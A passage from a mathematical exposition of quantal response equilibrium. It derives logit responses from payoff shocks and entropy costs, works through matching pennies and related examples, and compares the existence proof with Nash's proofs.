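At λ = 0 the bound is 1/J, the exact probability under uniform choice. As λ grows, the bound falls exponentially, and it falls faster for players with a larger payoff range R. In matching pennies, Column's payoffs run from −1 to 1, so R = 2, and at λ = 1 Column must play each action at least 11.9% of the time. Row's payoffs run from −1 to 9, so R = 10, and Row's bound at the same λ is about 0.005%.

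*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) derives a similar bound, with twice the largest absolute payoff in place of R. For Row, this replaces 10 with 18 and makes the bound about 3,000 times smaller. The paper uses the bound to show that no action's probability falls too low while the players are learning. Each update averages a player's current strategy with a logit response, so if the current strategy and the response both satisfy the bound, the new strategy does too.

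One can also tighten the bound by replacing R with the most a player can gain by switching actions while the others' actions stay fixed, which may be much less than R. In the prisoner's dilemma above, R = 12, but switching never changes a player's payoff by more than 5. At λ = 0.4, using 5 instead of 12 raises the guaranteed probability of cooperation from 0.8% to 11.9%, not far below its equilibrium value of 16%.

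In a logit QRE at finite precision, therefore, no player with more than one action always takes the same one. Even mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is ruled out, although each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues value this property for empirical work because it makes the model logically consistent with every possible data set. If an action had probability zero, observing it once would refute the model.

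### The equilibrium of matching pennies

The proof shows that matching pennies has a logit QRE at every λ, but not where it is. With two players and two actions each, one can find it by substituting one player's response into the other's. At λ = 1, Column's response to q is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 4q))), and Row's response to that p is 1 / (1 + exp(−(12p − 2))). Together these formulas give a map g from the interval [0, 1] into itself.

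| Row's chance of Up (q) | Column's response (p) | Row's response to that, g(q) | g(q) − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.999 | 0.749 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.482 |
| 0.75 | 0.269 | 0.773 | 0.023 |
| 0.758 | 0.263 | 0.760 | 0.002 |
| 0.759 | 0.262 | 0.758 | −0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.231 | 0.685 | −0.115 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.361 | −0.639 |

Since g is continuous, with g(0) above 0 and g(1) below 1, g(q) − q must cross zero somewhere between q = 0 and q = 1. In the table, the crossing lies between 0.758 and 0.759, and halving the interval further gives q ≈ 0.7587 and p ≈ 0.2621. There is only one crossing, because a higher q lowers Column's p, and a lower p lowers Row's response, so g falls throughout. Applying g repeatedly would not have found the crossing, because from q = 0.75 it gives 0.773 and then 0.733, which is further away.

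One can check the result directly. When Column plays Left 26.2% of the time, Row expects 1.62 from Up and 0.48 from Down. The difference of 1.15 makes the odds in favour of Up about 3.1 to 1, so Row plays Up 76% of the time. Column then expects −0.52 from Left and 0.52 from Right. The odds against Left are about 2.8 to 1, so Column plays Left 26% of the time.

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one time in six. Both probabilities are higher in the QRE. Row's expected payoff also rises, from 0.67 to about 1.35, and Column's rises from 0 to about 0.25, even though neither player is maximising. Both can gain because their payoffs add up to 8 when they choose Up and Left, and to zero otherwise. They reach this combination about one time in five in the QRE, compared with one time in twelve in the Nash equilibrium.

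### Continuity is enough

Only steps 3 and 4 of the proof use the logit formula, and they rely only on the facts that its values are probability distributions and that it is continuous. The proof also works for any other quantal response function with these two properties. Whether a particular kind of noise produces a continuous response has to be proved separately.

Definitions of QRE often include more conditions than the existence proof uses. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues call a quantal response function regular if it satisfies four axioms. Interiority means that every action has positive probability, and continuity means that the probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs. Responsiveness means that an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and monotonicity means that a player chooses a better action more often than a worse one. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent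 Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also combines continuity, monotonicity and positive probabilities in one definition. Of the four axioms, Goeree and colleagues use only continuity to prove that a regular QRE exists.

The existence proof doesn't require monotonicity, the condition that players choose better actions more often. If λ is −1 in the logit formula, players choose *worse* actions more often, but the formula is still continuous, its denominator is still positive, and all five steps of the proof still work. In matching pennies, the equilibrium has the same p ≈ 0.262 as before, but q is now about 0.241. Row plays Down 76% of the time although Up pays 1.15 more, and Column plays Right 74% of the time although Left pays 1.03 more. Goeree and colleagues describe violations of monotonicity as a weak form of anti-rationality, and exclude them because they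 want a model of imperfect maximisers.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) use responses that aren't monotone in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They assume that some actions attract attention for reasons other than their payoffs, such as a low risk of regret, and add a fixed bonus to the expected payoffs of these focal actions before adding noise. Suppose that Down is focal for Row in matching pennies, with a bonus of 5, and that λ = 1. Row's response becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−(12p − 7))), and the equilibrium moves to q ≈ 0.437 and p ≈ 0.562. Before the bonus, Up's expected payoff is now about 4.7 higher than Down's, yet Row plays Up less than half the time.

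The bonus only shifts the payoffs by a constant, so the map stays continuous and Brouwer's theorem still applies. As Kovach and Tserenjigmid point out, this argument requires the focal actions and the bonus to be fixed before the players consider what the others will do. If Down became focal only when Column's p passed some threshold, Row's response would jump at that threshold and the proof would fail.

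They also observe that the proof doesn't require players to evaluate actions by expected payoff. It works with any theory of how people value uncertain prospects, as long as an action's value changes continuously with the other players' probabilities. A theory in which people treat every chance below 5% as zero wouldn't qualify, because an action's value could jump when a chance reached 5%.

Monotonicity can't replace continuity, either. Suppose that each player picks the better action 90% of the time and the worse one 10% of the time, regardless of the size of the difference, and tosses a coin when the two are equal. This rule gives every action positive probability and always favours the better one, but it has no equilibrium in matching pennies. The rule allows q to be only 0.9, 0.1 or 0.5, and Row's response differs from q in each case. If q = 0.9, Column plays Left 10% of the time, which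 is below the threshold of 1/6, so Row's response is 0.1. If q = 0.1, Column plays Left 90% of the time and Row's response is 0.9. If q = 0.5, Column tosses a coin and Row's response is again 0.9.

If indifferent players could mix the two actions in any proportion from 10% to 90%, the game would again have an equilibrium, at q = 1/2 and p = 1/6. But the response would then be a set of strategies instead of a single one, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't cover such maps. With an error rate of 20% instead of 10%, the original coin-tossing rule does have an equilibrium, at q = 0.8 and p = 0.2, because Column's errors alone keep p above 1/6. Whether a discontinuous rule like this one has an equilibrium depends on the numbers in the particular game.

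## Where does the noise come from, and which kinds give a continuous response?

The existence proof works for any continuous response, whatever causes the noise. Economists explain the noise in three main ways. In the first, players maximise, but their payoffs include random shocks that nobody else can see. In the second, choosing precisely takes effort, and players weigh that effort against the benefit. The third leaves the cause open and lists properties that a reasonable response should have. The first two give a continuous response only under certain conditions, while the third assumes continuity.

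### Random shocks to payoffs

In the random utility model, each action a has a random shock ε(a) added to its expected payoff u(a), and the player picks the action with the highest total. The shock may be an error of perception, as in the experiments with lights and sounds, or a real part of the payoff, such as the player's envy or generosity. The player knows the shocks before choosing, but everyone else knows only their distribution, so the choice looks random to them.

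With two actions, let Δ = u(1) − u(2). The player chooses action 1 if ε(2) − ε(1) is less than Δ, so the probability of action 1 is F(Δ), where F is the distribution function of ε(2) − ε(1). F jumps at any value that this difference takes with positive probability, called an atom, and is continuous if there are no atoms. The table applies four kinds of shock to Row in matching pennies, where Up is better than Down by Δ = 12p − 2.

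| Shocks to Up and Down | Row's chance of playing Up | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and normal, standard deviation 1 | Standard normal distribution function at Δ/√2 | Yes |
| Uniform from −5 to 5, always opposite | 1/2 + Δ/20, cut off at 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Uniform from −5 to 5, always equal | 0 if Δ < 0, and 1 if Δ > 0 | No |
| Up gets 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, Down gets 0 | 0 if Δ < −0.5, 1 if Δ > 0.5, and 1/2 in between | No |

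Normal shocks give the probit response, the main alternative to logit in applied work. Opposite uniform shocks give Rosenthal's linear response, with the same constant of 0.1 as before. Equal shocks cancel out and leave an exact best response, even though each shock is spread evenly over an interval. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, warn about cases like this, where every shock has a density but ties still occur with positive probability.

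Shocks of ±0.5 can leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose Column's payoff for Left also has such a shock, and players toss a coin when two totals are equal. Row's response jumps at p = 1/8 and p = 5/24, and Column's jumps at q = 3/8 and q = 5/8. Row's probability of Up, q, can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so Column never faces a tie, and its probability of Left, p, can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Row responds to these values of p with q = 0, 1 and 1 respectively, so q would have to be 0 or 1 in an equilibrium. But Column responds to q = 0 with p = 1, to which Row responds with q = 1, and Column responds to q = 1 with p = 0, to which Row responds with q = 0. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

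An equilibrium does exist if players may break ties in any proportion. At q = 5/8 and p = 5/24, Row is indifferent after a bad shock and must then choose Up a quarter of the time, while Column is indifferent after a good shock and must then choose Left 5/12 of the time. Gui and Taşkesen allow this, but the response is then a set of strategies rather than a single one, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply.

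### Why a joint density is enough

McKelvey and Palfrey avoid the problem by requiring each player's shocks to have a joint density, which is a function whose integral over any region of shocks is the probability of that region. A region with no volume therefore has probability zero.

For fixed payoffs u, actions a and b tie only if ε(a) − ε(b) = u(b) − u(a). With two actions, the shocks that satisfy this equation form a line in the plane, and with three they form a plane in space. In general they form a flat surface with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of actions, so ties have probability zero.

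Now let the payoffs move toward u. For any shocks that don't produce a tie at u, the winning action leads by some margin. Once every payoff differs from its value at u by less than half that margin, the same action wins. So for all shocks except a set of probability zero, the player's choice eventually equals the choice at u. By the dominated convergence theorem, which covers averages of bounded quantities, the choice probabilities converge to their values at u. The response is therefore continuous, and Brouwer's theorem gives an equilibrium.

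A joint density is sufficient for a continuous response but not necessary. The opposite uniform shocks in the table all lie on one line in the plane, so they have no joint density, but their difference has no atoms, so the response is still continuous.

McKelvey and Palfrey also require the shocks to average zero and to be independent across players. The existence proof works without the zero average, since a nonzero average only adds a constant to an action's payoff. It does rely on independence, because if Row's shocks were correlated with Column's, their choices would be correlated too, and multiplying their separate probabilities would give the wrong expected payoffs. The shocks to one player's different actions may be correlated.

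### From Gumbel shocks to the logit formula

The logit response comes from independent shocks with a Gumbel distribution, also known as the extreme value or double exponential distribution. Its distribution function is G(x) = exp(−exp(−λx)), and its density is g(x) = λ exp(−λx) exp(−exp(−λx)). The mean isn't zero, but subtracting it from both shocks leaves their difference unchanged.

Suppose that ε(1) = x. The player chooses action 1 if ε(2) is less than x + Δ, which has probability G(x + Δ). Averaging over x gives

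P(1) = ∫ g(x) G(x + Δ) dx = ∫ λ exp(−λx) exp(−exp(−λx)(1 + exp(−λΔ))) dx,

where x runs over the whole number line. Substitute t = exp(−λx). As x goes from −∞ to ∞, t falls from ∞ to 0, and dt = −λ exp(−λx) dx. The integral becomes

P(1) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + exp(−λΔ))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ)),

with t running from 0 to ∞. This is the logit formula. With more actions, there is one factor G for each rival action, and the exponentials add up in the same way.

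The standard deviation of each shock is π/(λ√6), or about 1.28/λ, so the precision λ is inversely proportional to the size of the shocks. In matching pennies, the standard deviation is about 6.4 at λ = 0.2, which is large compared with most of the payoff differences, and about 0.64 at λ = 2.

### Equilibrium with private shocks

If the shocks are real parts of the payoffs, nobody in a QRE makes a mistake. Each player privately observes their own shocks and follows a rule that assigns an action to every possible set of them. A profile of such rules is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if every player's rule is a best response to the others' rules. In the logit QRE of matching pennies at λ = 1, Row plays Up unless the shock to Down exceeds the shock to Up by more than 1.15. Column plays Right unless the shock to Left exceeds the shock to Right by more than 1.03. Each rule is a best response to the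 other, and together they produce the QRE probabilities of 76% for Up and 26% for Left.

The players can also be populations in which nobody randomises. *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2023) describes a vaccination game between health workers and the general public. An unvaccinated health worker gets 0 against an unvaccinated member of the public and 7 against a vaccinated one, while a vaccinated health worker gets 1 and 3. If the health worker is unvaccinated, the member of the public gets 1 without the vaccine and 2 with it. If the health worker is vaccinated, the member of the public gets 16 without it and 4 with it. The shocks represent individual circumstances, such as underlying health conditions. With Gumbel shocks and λ = 0.5, about 60% of health workers and 3% of the public get vaccinated in the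 QRE. The public mostly relies on the health workers, and people in either group who depart from the majority do so because of their own circumstances.

In 1973, Harsanyi added private shocks to games to study what happens as the shocks vanish. He attached each shock to a combination of actions instead of a single action.

### A cost of precision

In the second account, the player chooses a mixed strategy directly, but precision is costly. The usual measure of imprecision is the entropy H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. With J actions, entropy ranges from 0, when one action is certain, to ln J, when choice is uniform. In *Rational Imprecision*, Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) model the cost of reducing mistakes as the resulting reduction in entropy. If each unit of reduction costs 1/λ, the strategy p costs (ln J − H(p))/λ.

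Suppose that Column plays Left a quarter of the time, so that Up pays 1.5 and Down pays 0.5, and let λ = 1.

| Row's chance of Up | Expected payoff | Cost of precision | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 73% | 1.23 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 1.40 | 0.37 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Compared with tossing a coin, always playing Up raises Row's expected payoff by 0.50 but brings a penalty of 0.69, so Row does better with the coin. The best choice is to play Up with a probability of about 73%, which is the logit response to a payoff difference of 1.

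To derive this in general, drop the constant ln J and maximise

Σ p(a)u(a) + H(p)/λ

over all p whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier μ to the sum and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

u(a) − (ln p(a) + 1)/λ − μ = 0.

Solving for p(a) gives p(a) = exp(λu(a)) · exp(−1 − λμ). The second factor is the same for every action, and the probabilities sum to 1, so it must equal 1/Σ exp(λu(b)), which gives the logit response. No probability is zero at the optimum, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability increases from zero. The solution is the only maximum, because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that its graph curves downward in every direction.

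Adding the entropy term H(σᵢ)/λᵢ to each player i's expected payoff gives a new game. A profile is a Nash equilibrium of the new game if every player's strategy maximises this sum, given the others' strategies. The logit response is the only strategy that does this, so the logit QRE of the original game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the new one.

Each player in the new game has exactly one best response, and it changes continuously with the others' strategies, so Brouwer's theorem applies. This holds even though the game isn't a finite game with mixed strategies in the usual sense, because entropy isn't an average of payoffs from a table.

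### Other costs

Other costs can replace entropy. In *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) prove that the response is unique and continuous for every strictly convex cost, meaning one whose graph curves upward in every direction. The equilibria are again the Nash equilibria of the game with the costs included.

Continuity has a short proof when the cost is continuous. Let payoffs uᵏ converge to u, and let pᵏ be the best strategy at uᵏ. The limit of any convergent subsequence of the pᵏ is optimal at u, because each pᵏ does at least as well as every alternative at uᵏ and the objective is continuous. There is only one optimum at u, so all convergent subsequences have the same limit. Since the simplex is compact, the whole sequence converges to that optimum.

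For example, a quadratic cost of 5Σp(a)² gives Row the probability 1/2 + Δ/20, cut off at 0 and 1, which is Rosenthal's linear response again. The response is continuous, but it gives very bad actions zero probability.

If a cost is convex but not strictly convex, the response can jump. Shukla and colleagues give the example of a cost based on the total variation distance from uniform choice, which for two actions is |q − 1/2|. Suppose Row maximises λ times the expected payoff minus this cost, with λ = 2. The cost rises at a constant rate as q moves away from 1/2, so Row stays at 1/2 while the payoffs differ by less than 0.5 and goes all the way to 0 or 1 when they differ by more. This is the same staircase as with shocks of ±0.5. When the difference is exactly 0.5, every probability from 1/2 to 1 for the better action is equally good, so the response is again a set of strategies. With the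 costs included, the game still has a Nash equilibrium, in which players may choose any of the tied strategies. Shukla and colleagues derive this from Rosen's theorem on games with concave payoffs, which requires only that the costs be convex.

### How the two accounts are related

Logit can be derived from either shocks or a cost, and Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) generalised this result in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*. They proved that if the shocks have a strictly positive joint density and the response is continuously differentiable, the same choice probabilities also result from maximising expected payoff minus some strictly convex cost. The shocks need not be independent or identically distributed.

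The link is the function W(u), the expected value of the highest total when the payoffs are u. A small increase in u(a) raises the highest total by the same amount if the player is choosing a and otherwise has no effect, so the derivative of W with respect to u(a) is the probability of choosing a. For Gumbel shocks, W(u) is (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λu(b)) plus a constant, and its derivative gives the logit formula. This logarithm term is also the maximum of expected payoff plus H/λ. For other shocks, Hofbauer and Sandholm recover the cost of a strategy p as the maximum over u of Σ p(a)u(a) − W(u). *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) uses the derivative rule as the basis for models that start from a cost. In these models, the rule holds even if no shocks could produce the same choices.

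With two actions the cost and shock accounts are equivalent, as *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) shows, but with four or more the cost account is strictly broader because some costs do not correspond to any shocks. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example −Σ ln p(a). Additive shocks require, for instance, that an improvement in action b draw fewer choices away from action a if action c has already improved and taken some. Responses derived from a cost can violate such conditions.

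Gui and Taşkesen extend the link to shocks whose correlation is unknown. Their example is a retailer who chooses among several prices and sees the profit only at the price it posts. The retailer can learn how uncertain each price is but not how the uncertainties move together. Gui and Taşkesen assume that such a player is optimistic and believes in the dependence between shocks that makes the expected highest total as large as possible. If each shock's distribution function Fₐ is continuous and strictly increasing where it lies between 0 and 1, the equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a game in which each player's payoff has the extra term

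Σ ∫ Fₐ⁻¹(t) dt, with t running from 1 − p(a) to 1.

Under the optimistic belief, the player chooses a exactly when a's shock is among the top fraction p(a) of its possible values, and the integral adds up those values. For an exponential shock with mean 1/λ, shifted to average zero, Fₐ⁻¹(t) = −(1 + ln(1 − t))/λ and the integral is −p(a) ln p(a)/λ. The sum over actions is H(p)/λ, so the response is logit. Logit choices can therefore come from independent Gumbel shocks or from dependent exponential ones, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

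### Axioms instead of causes

Goeree and colleagues (2005) start from the four axioms of a regular response: interiority, continuity, responsiveness and monotonicity. If the shocks have a joint density that is positive everywhere, the response satisfies the first three axioms but can violate monotonicity.

In one example from Goeree and colleagues, three actions pay 1, 2 and 3 and have independent normal shocks, with variance 10 for the first action and 0.01 for the other two. The player chooses the worst action about 26% of the time, because its shock is sometimes very large, and almost never chooses the second. (Goeree and colleagues put the first figure at roughly one half, which would require a much larger variance.) The response is continuous, so an equilibrium exists in any game where players respond this way, but it is not monotone, meaning that better actions are not always chosen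 more often. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that with enough freedom over the shocks a QRE can match any behaviour. Monotonicity does hold if swapping the labels of the actions leaves the joint distribution of the shocks unchanged, as it does for independent and identically distributed shocks.

The axioms also allow responses that no additive shocks can produce. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three actions in which the probability of action 1 is proportional to

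exp(u₁) / (1 + u₂² + u₃²),

and the other two follow the same pattern. Every probability is positive and varies smoothly. The odds of action 1 against action 2 are exp(u₁)(1 + u₁² + u₃²) to exp(u₂)(1 + u₂² + u₃²). The function exp(x)(1 + x² + c²) increases with x for any constant c, because its derivative, exp(x)((1 + x)² + c²), is never negative and vanishes at most at one point. So the better of two actions is always more likely, and raising an action's payoff improves its odds against each of the others. All four axioms therefore hold.

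Now let u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, and raise u₃ from −1 to 0. The probability of action 1 rises from 72.4% to 73.1%. Additive shocks can't produce this increase, because improving action 3 can only turn choices of action 1 into choices of action 3. A cost of precision can't explain the example either. Adding a constant to all three payoffs changes the probabilities here, but under a cost of precision it would change the value of every strategy equally and leave the probabilities the same.

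It can be useful for responses to depend on the level of payoffs. Goeree and colleagues observe that an error of 25 cents is unlikely when the stakes are pennies but common when they are hundreds of dollars. If payoffs are positive, the shocks can multiply them. A player who maximises u(a)^λ · ε(a) also maximises its logarithm, λ ln u(a) + ln ε(a). If the logarithms of the shocks are independent standard Gumbel variables, the probability of an action is proportional to u(a)^λ, and λ = 1 gives Luce's ratio rule. In experiments by Laury and Holt, choices did not become less variable as payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, which fits the power rule better than logit with a fixed λ. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that, among rules that make an action's probability proportional to an increasing function of its own payoff, only logit can come from additive shocks or from a cost of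 the kind they study.

Allowing a wider class of responses doesn't always add equilibria. Goeree and colleagues show that in matching pennies, independent, identically distributed shocks can produce every regular QRE if each player has a separate precision. For example, q = 0.9 and p = 0.3 is a logit QRE if λ is about 1.37 for Row and 0.53 for Column.

### Why a tremble is not enough

A simpler way to add noise is a fixed tremble, where the player makes an exact best response with probability 1 − ε and picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε. Every action then has positive probability, but the response still jumps. With ε = 0.01, Row plays Up 0.5% of the time when p is just below 1/6 and 99.5% of the time when p is just above it.

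Brouwer's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a best response with trembles. The rule that picked the better action 90% of the time and had no equilibrium in matching pennies was a tremble with ε = 0.2. Trembles fit the random utility model if all the shocks are zero with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, one action picked at random gets a bonus too large for any payoff difference to outweigh. The difference between two shocks then has an atom at zero, so the response jumps when two actions have equal payoffs.

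The jump comes from the best response, because mixing a continuous response with uniform choice gives another continuous response. A player who makes a logit response 99% of the time and trembles otherwise, choosing uniformly at random, therefore satisfies the conditions of the existence proof. If players tremble around an exact best response, proving existence takes a different argument. One option is to average the payoffs over everyone's trembles, treat the result as a new finite game, and apply Nash's theorem to it.

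## How does this proof differ from Nash's, and can it recover Nash's result?

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in which all players make exact best responses. He could not apply Brouwer's theorem directly to best responses because they can change abruptly when other players' strategies change slightly, so he published two proofs that avoid this problem. A third approach uses logit responses to prove that a QRE exists at every precision, then lets the precision grow without limit.

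### Why Brouwer's theorem fails for best responses

In matching pennies, Row's best response jumps from q = 0 to q = 1 at p = 1/6, where every q is a best response. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous function, so we would have to pick a single q at p = 1/6. Any choice leaves the function discontinuous, because it is 0 on one side of p = 1/6 and 1 on the other. Column's best response has the same problem at q = 1/2.

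Most choices also leave the map without a fixed point. Suppose we pick q₀ for Row at p = 1/6 and p₀ for Column at q = 1/2. Any fixed point of the resulting map is a pair of best responses, so it must be the game's only Nash equilibrium, q = 1/2 and p = 1/6. The map therefore has a fixed point only if q₀ = 1/2 and p₀ = 1/6, and we would have to know the equilibrium already to pick those values.

### Nash's first proof: keep the whole set

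Kakutani's 1941 theorem extends Brouwer's to maps whose values are sets. Let C be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of Euclidean space, and let Φ assign to each point x in C a nonempty, convex subset Φ(x) of C. Suppose Φ has a closed graph, meaning that if xₖ converges to x, yₖ converges to y, and each yₖ belongs to Φ(xₖ), then y belongs to Φ(x). Then some point x in C belongs to Φ(x). If every Φ(x) is a single point, a closed graph is the same as continuity, and the theorem reduces to Brouwer's.

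Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, needed only about a page to apply it. One profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second. A Nash equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Let Φ(σ) be the set of profiles that counter σ. It meets the three conditions for these reasons:

- Φ(σ) is nonempty because each player has finitely many actions, and at least one of them has the highest expected payoff.
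- Φ(σ) is convex because the expected payoff of a mixture is the average of the payoffs of its parts. If two strategies both earn the maximum, so does every mixture of them.
- The graph is closed because expected payoffs are continuous. If τᵏ counters σᵏ, then each player i earns at least as much from τᵏ as from any action a when the others play σᵏ. This inequality holds for every k, so it also holds in the limit.

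Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile that is a best response to itself. In matching pennies, this profile is (1/2, 1/6). Both players are indifferent there, so Φ maps the profile to the entire square.

Both convexity and the closed graph are necessary. If an indifferent Row may choose Up or Down but may not mix, and likewise for Column, the graph is still closed, but Row's set at p = 1/6 is {0, 1}, which isn't convex, and the game has no equilibrium. If an indifferent Row must instead choose Up, the set is a single point and so is convex. But the graph is not closed, because q = 0 for every p just below 1/6 and q = 1 at 1/6, and the game again has no equilibrium.

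Nash thanked David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem as a way to simplify the proof. Kakutani's theorem can itself be proved from Brouwer's. To prove it for a triangle, we cut the triangle into small triangles, pick any point of Φ(v) at each corner v, and let the map vary linearly in between. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the corners of the small triangle containing x, and let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the points picked there. Then x is a weighted average w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃. Because the map is linear on this small triangle and fixes x, x also equals w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃.

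Repeating this with finer and finer subdivisions gives a sequence of points x, each with its own weights and three y's. By compactness, all of these converge along some subsequence. The small triangles shrink, so their corners converge to the same limit x* as x does. Because Φ has a closed graph, the limit of each yⱼ belongs to Φ(x*). Since x* is a weighted average of those limits and Φ(x*) is convex, x* belongs to Φ(x*) too. The argument is the same in higher dimensions, and the nearest-point map from the proof of Brouwer's theorem extends it to other compact, convex sets.

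### Nash's second proof: change the map

A year later, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, returned to the problem, this time with Brouwer's theorem alone. He replaced the best response with a continuous map that has the right fixed points. Jiang and Leyton-Brown write the map out in full. For a profile σ, let uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff and uᵢ(a, σ) the expected payoff of switching to action a. The gain from switching, counted as zero if it is a loss, is

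φᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, σ) − uᵢ(σ)).

The map adds each action's gain to its probability and rescales the total to 1:

σ′ᵢ(a) = (σᵢ(a) + φᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ φᵢ(b)),

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. In matching pennies at q = p = 1/2, Up pays 4 and Down pays 0, so Row averages 2 and would gain 2 by switching to Up. The map takes Row's probability of Up from 0.5 to (0.5 + 2)/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.83. Column is indifferent and has nothing to gain, so p stays at 0.5.

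The gains are continuous functions of the profile, the denominator is at least 1, and the new probabilities sum to 1. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives a fixed point. The proof must still show that the fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of the map. No player can gain by switching strategies, so every φ is zero and the map leaves the profile unchanged.

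For the other direction, let σ be a fixed point and consider any player i. The player's expected payoff is an average over the actions that σᵢ actually uses, so at least one of these actions, say a, pays no more than the average. For this action φᵢ(a) = 0, and the fixed-point equation becomes

σᵢ(a) = σᵢ(a) / (1 + Σ φᵢ(b)).

Since σᵢ(a) is positive, the sum must be zero, and so must each of its terms. So no action gives the player more than their current payoff. The same is true of every other player, so σ is a Nash equilibrium.

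This map isn't a response in the sense used so far, because its output depends on the player's own current strategy as well as on the others'. It also isn't a theory of how people play. Feige (2024), in *Nash equilibrium and Sperner's lemma*, points out that the proof gives no guarantee that applying the map repeatedly approaches a fixed point. In matching pennies, if we start from q = p = 1/2 and apply the map nine times, the profile circles the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/6) and ends at about (0.73, 0.57), further from it than where it started.

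Other continuous maps have the same fixed points as Nash's. In one example, each player maximises expected payoff minus a penalty of η times the squared distance from their *current* strategy. The penalty is strictly convex, so the maximiser is unique and varies continuously with the profile. Suppose that σ is a fixed point but some player could gain g > 0 by switching to an action a. Moving a small fraction t of the way from their current strategy to a raises the expected payoff by tg, while the penalty is only a multiple of t², so for small enough t the move raises the penalised payoff. This is a contradiction, because at a fixed point each player's current strategy already maximises the penalised payoff. Every fixed point is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium, for any η > 0.

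The entropy penalty behind the logit response is lowest at uniform choice, not at the player's current strategy, so it shifts the player's choices toward uniform even at equilibrium. A logit QRE is therefore usually not a Nash equilibrium, and to reach one we have to let the penalty shrink to zero.

### The third route: let the precision grow

Together with the existence proof for QRE, the limit theorem of McKelvey and Palfrey gives a new proof of Nash's theorem.

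Suppose all players have the same precision λₖ, where λₖ is any sequence that grows without limit. For each k, Brouwer's theorem gives a logit QRE σᵏ. The set of profiles is compact, so some subsequence of the σᵏ converges to a profile σ*. We need to show that each player uses only best responses in σ*.

Suppose that an action a of player i is not a best response to σ*. Then some other action b is better by a positive amount, which we call 2δ. Expected payoffs are continuous, so for all large enough k in the subsequence, b is better than a by at least δ when the others play σᵏ. In a logit response, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of λ times the payoff difference, so

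σᵏᵢ(a) ≤ exp(−λₖδ) · σᵏᵢ(b) ≤ exp(−λₖδ).

The right-hand side goes to zero, so σ*ᵢ(a) = 0. Therefore, in σ*, every player puts positive probability only on best responses to σ*. Mixtures of best responses are best responses, so σ* is a Nash equilibrium.

The bound on the probability of a falls faster with λ the worse a is than b. If a is worse by 0.1, the bound is 0.37 at λ = 10 but less than 0.00005 at λ = 100. If the two actions are equally good in the limit, the argument doesn't restrict the probability of a, so the limit can be a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, the QRE is about (0.759, 0.262) at λ = 1, (0.540, 0.168) at λ = 10 and (0.504, 0.167) at λ = 100, approaching the Nash equilibrium at (1/2, 1/6).

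The subsequence is necessary because a game can have several QRE at the same λ. In the battle of the sexes, a sequence of QRE might alternate between one in which the first player nearly always gives way and one in which the second does. This sequence has no limit, but its odd and even terms each converge to a Nash equilibrium. The proof gives no rule for choosing the subsequence, just as Brouwer's theorem gives no rule for finding a fixed point.

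The proof doesn't depend on the logit form. Suppose each player maximises u(a) + ε(a)/λ, where the shocks ε have any fixed joint density. An action whose payoff is at least δ lower than a better action's is chosen only if its shock exceeds the better action's by at least λδ, and the probability of that goes to zero as λ grows. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

This route resembles the proof of Kakutani's theorem. Both replace a jump with steep continuous maps, apply Brouwer's theorem to each map, and use compactness to take a limit. The maps here are quantal responses, so each of their fixed points is a prediction about play, whereas the maps used to prove Kakutani's theorem are arbitrary and we discard them afterwards.

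Logit responses also give a proof of an older result, von Neumann's minimax theorem. It concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and states that every finite game of this kind has a value v such that one player can guarantee an average of at least v and the other can hold that average to at most v. Nash noted that this is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium in such games, which the logit argument establishes.

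### Nash equilibria that no QRE approaches

By the theorem, every limit of logit QRE is a Nash equilibrium, but the converse is false. In one counterexample, two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

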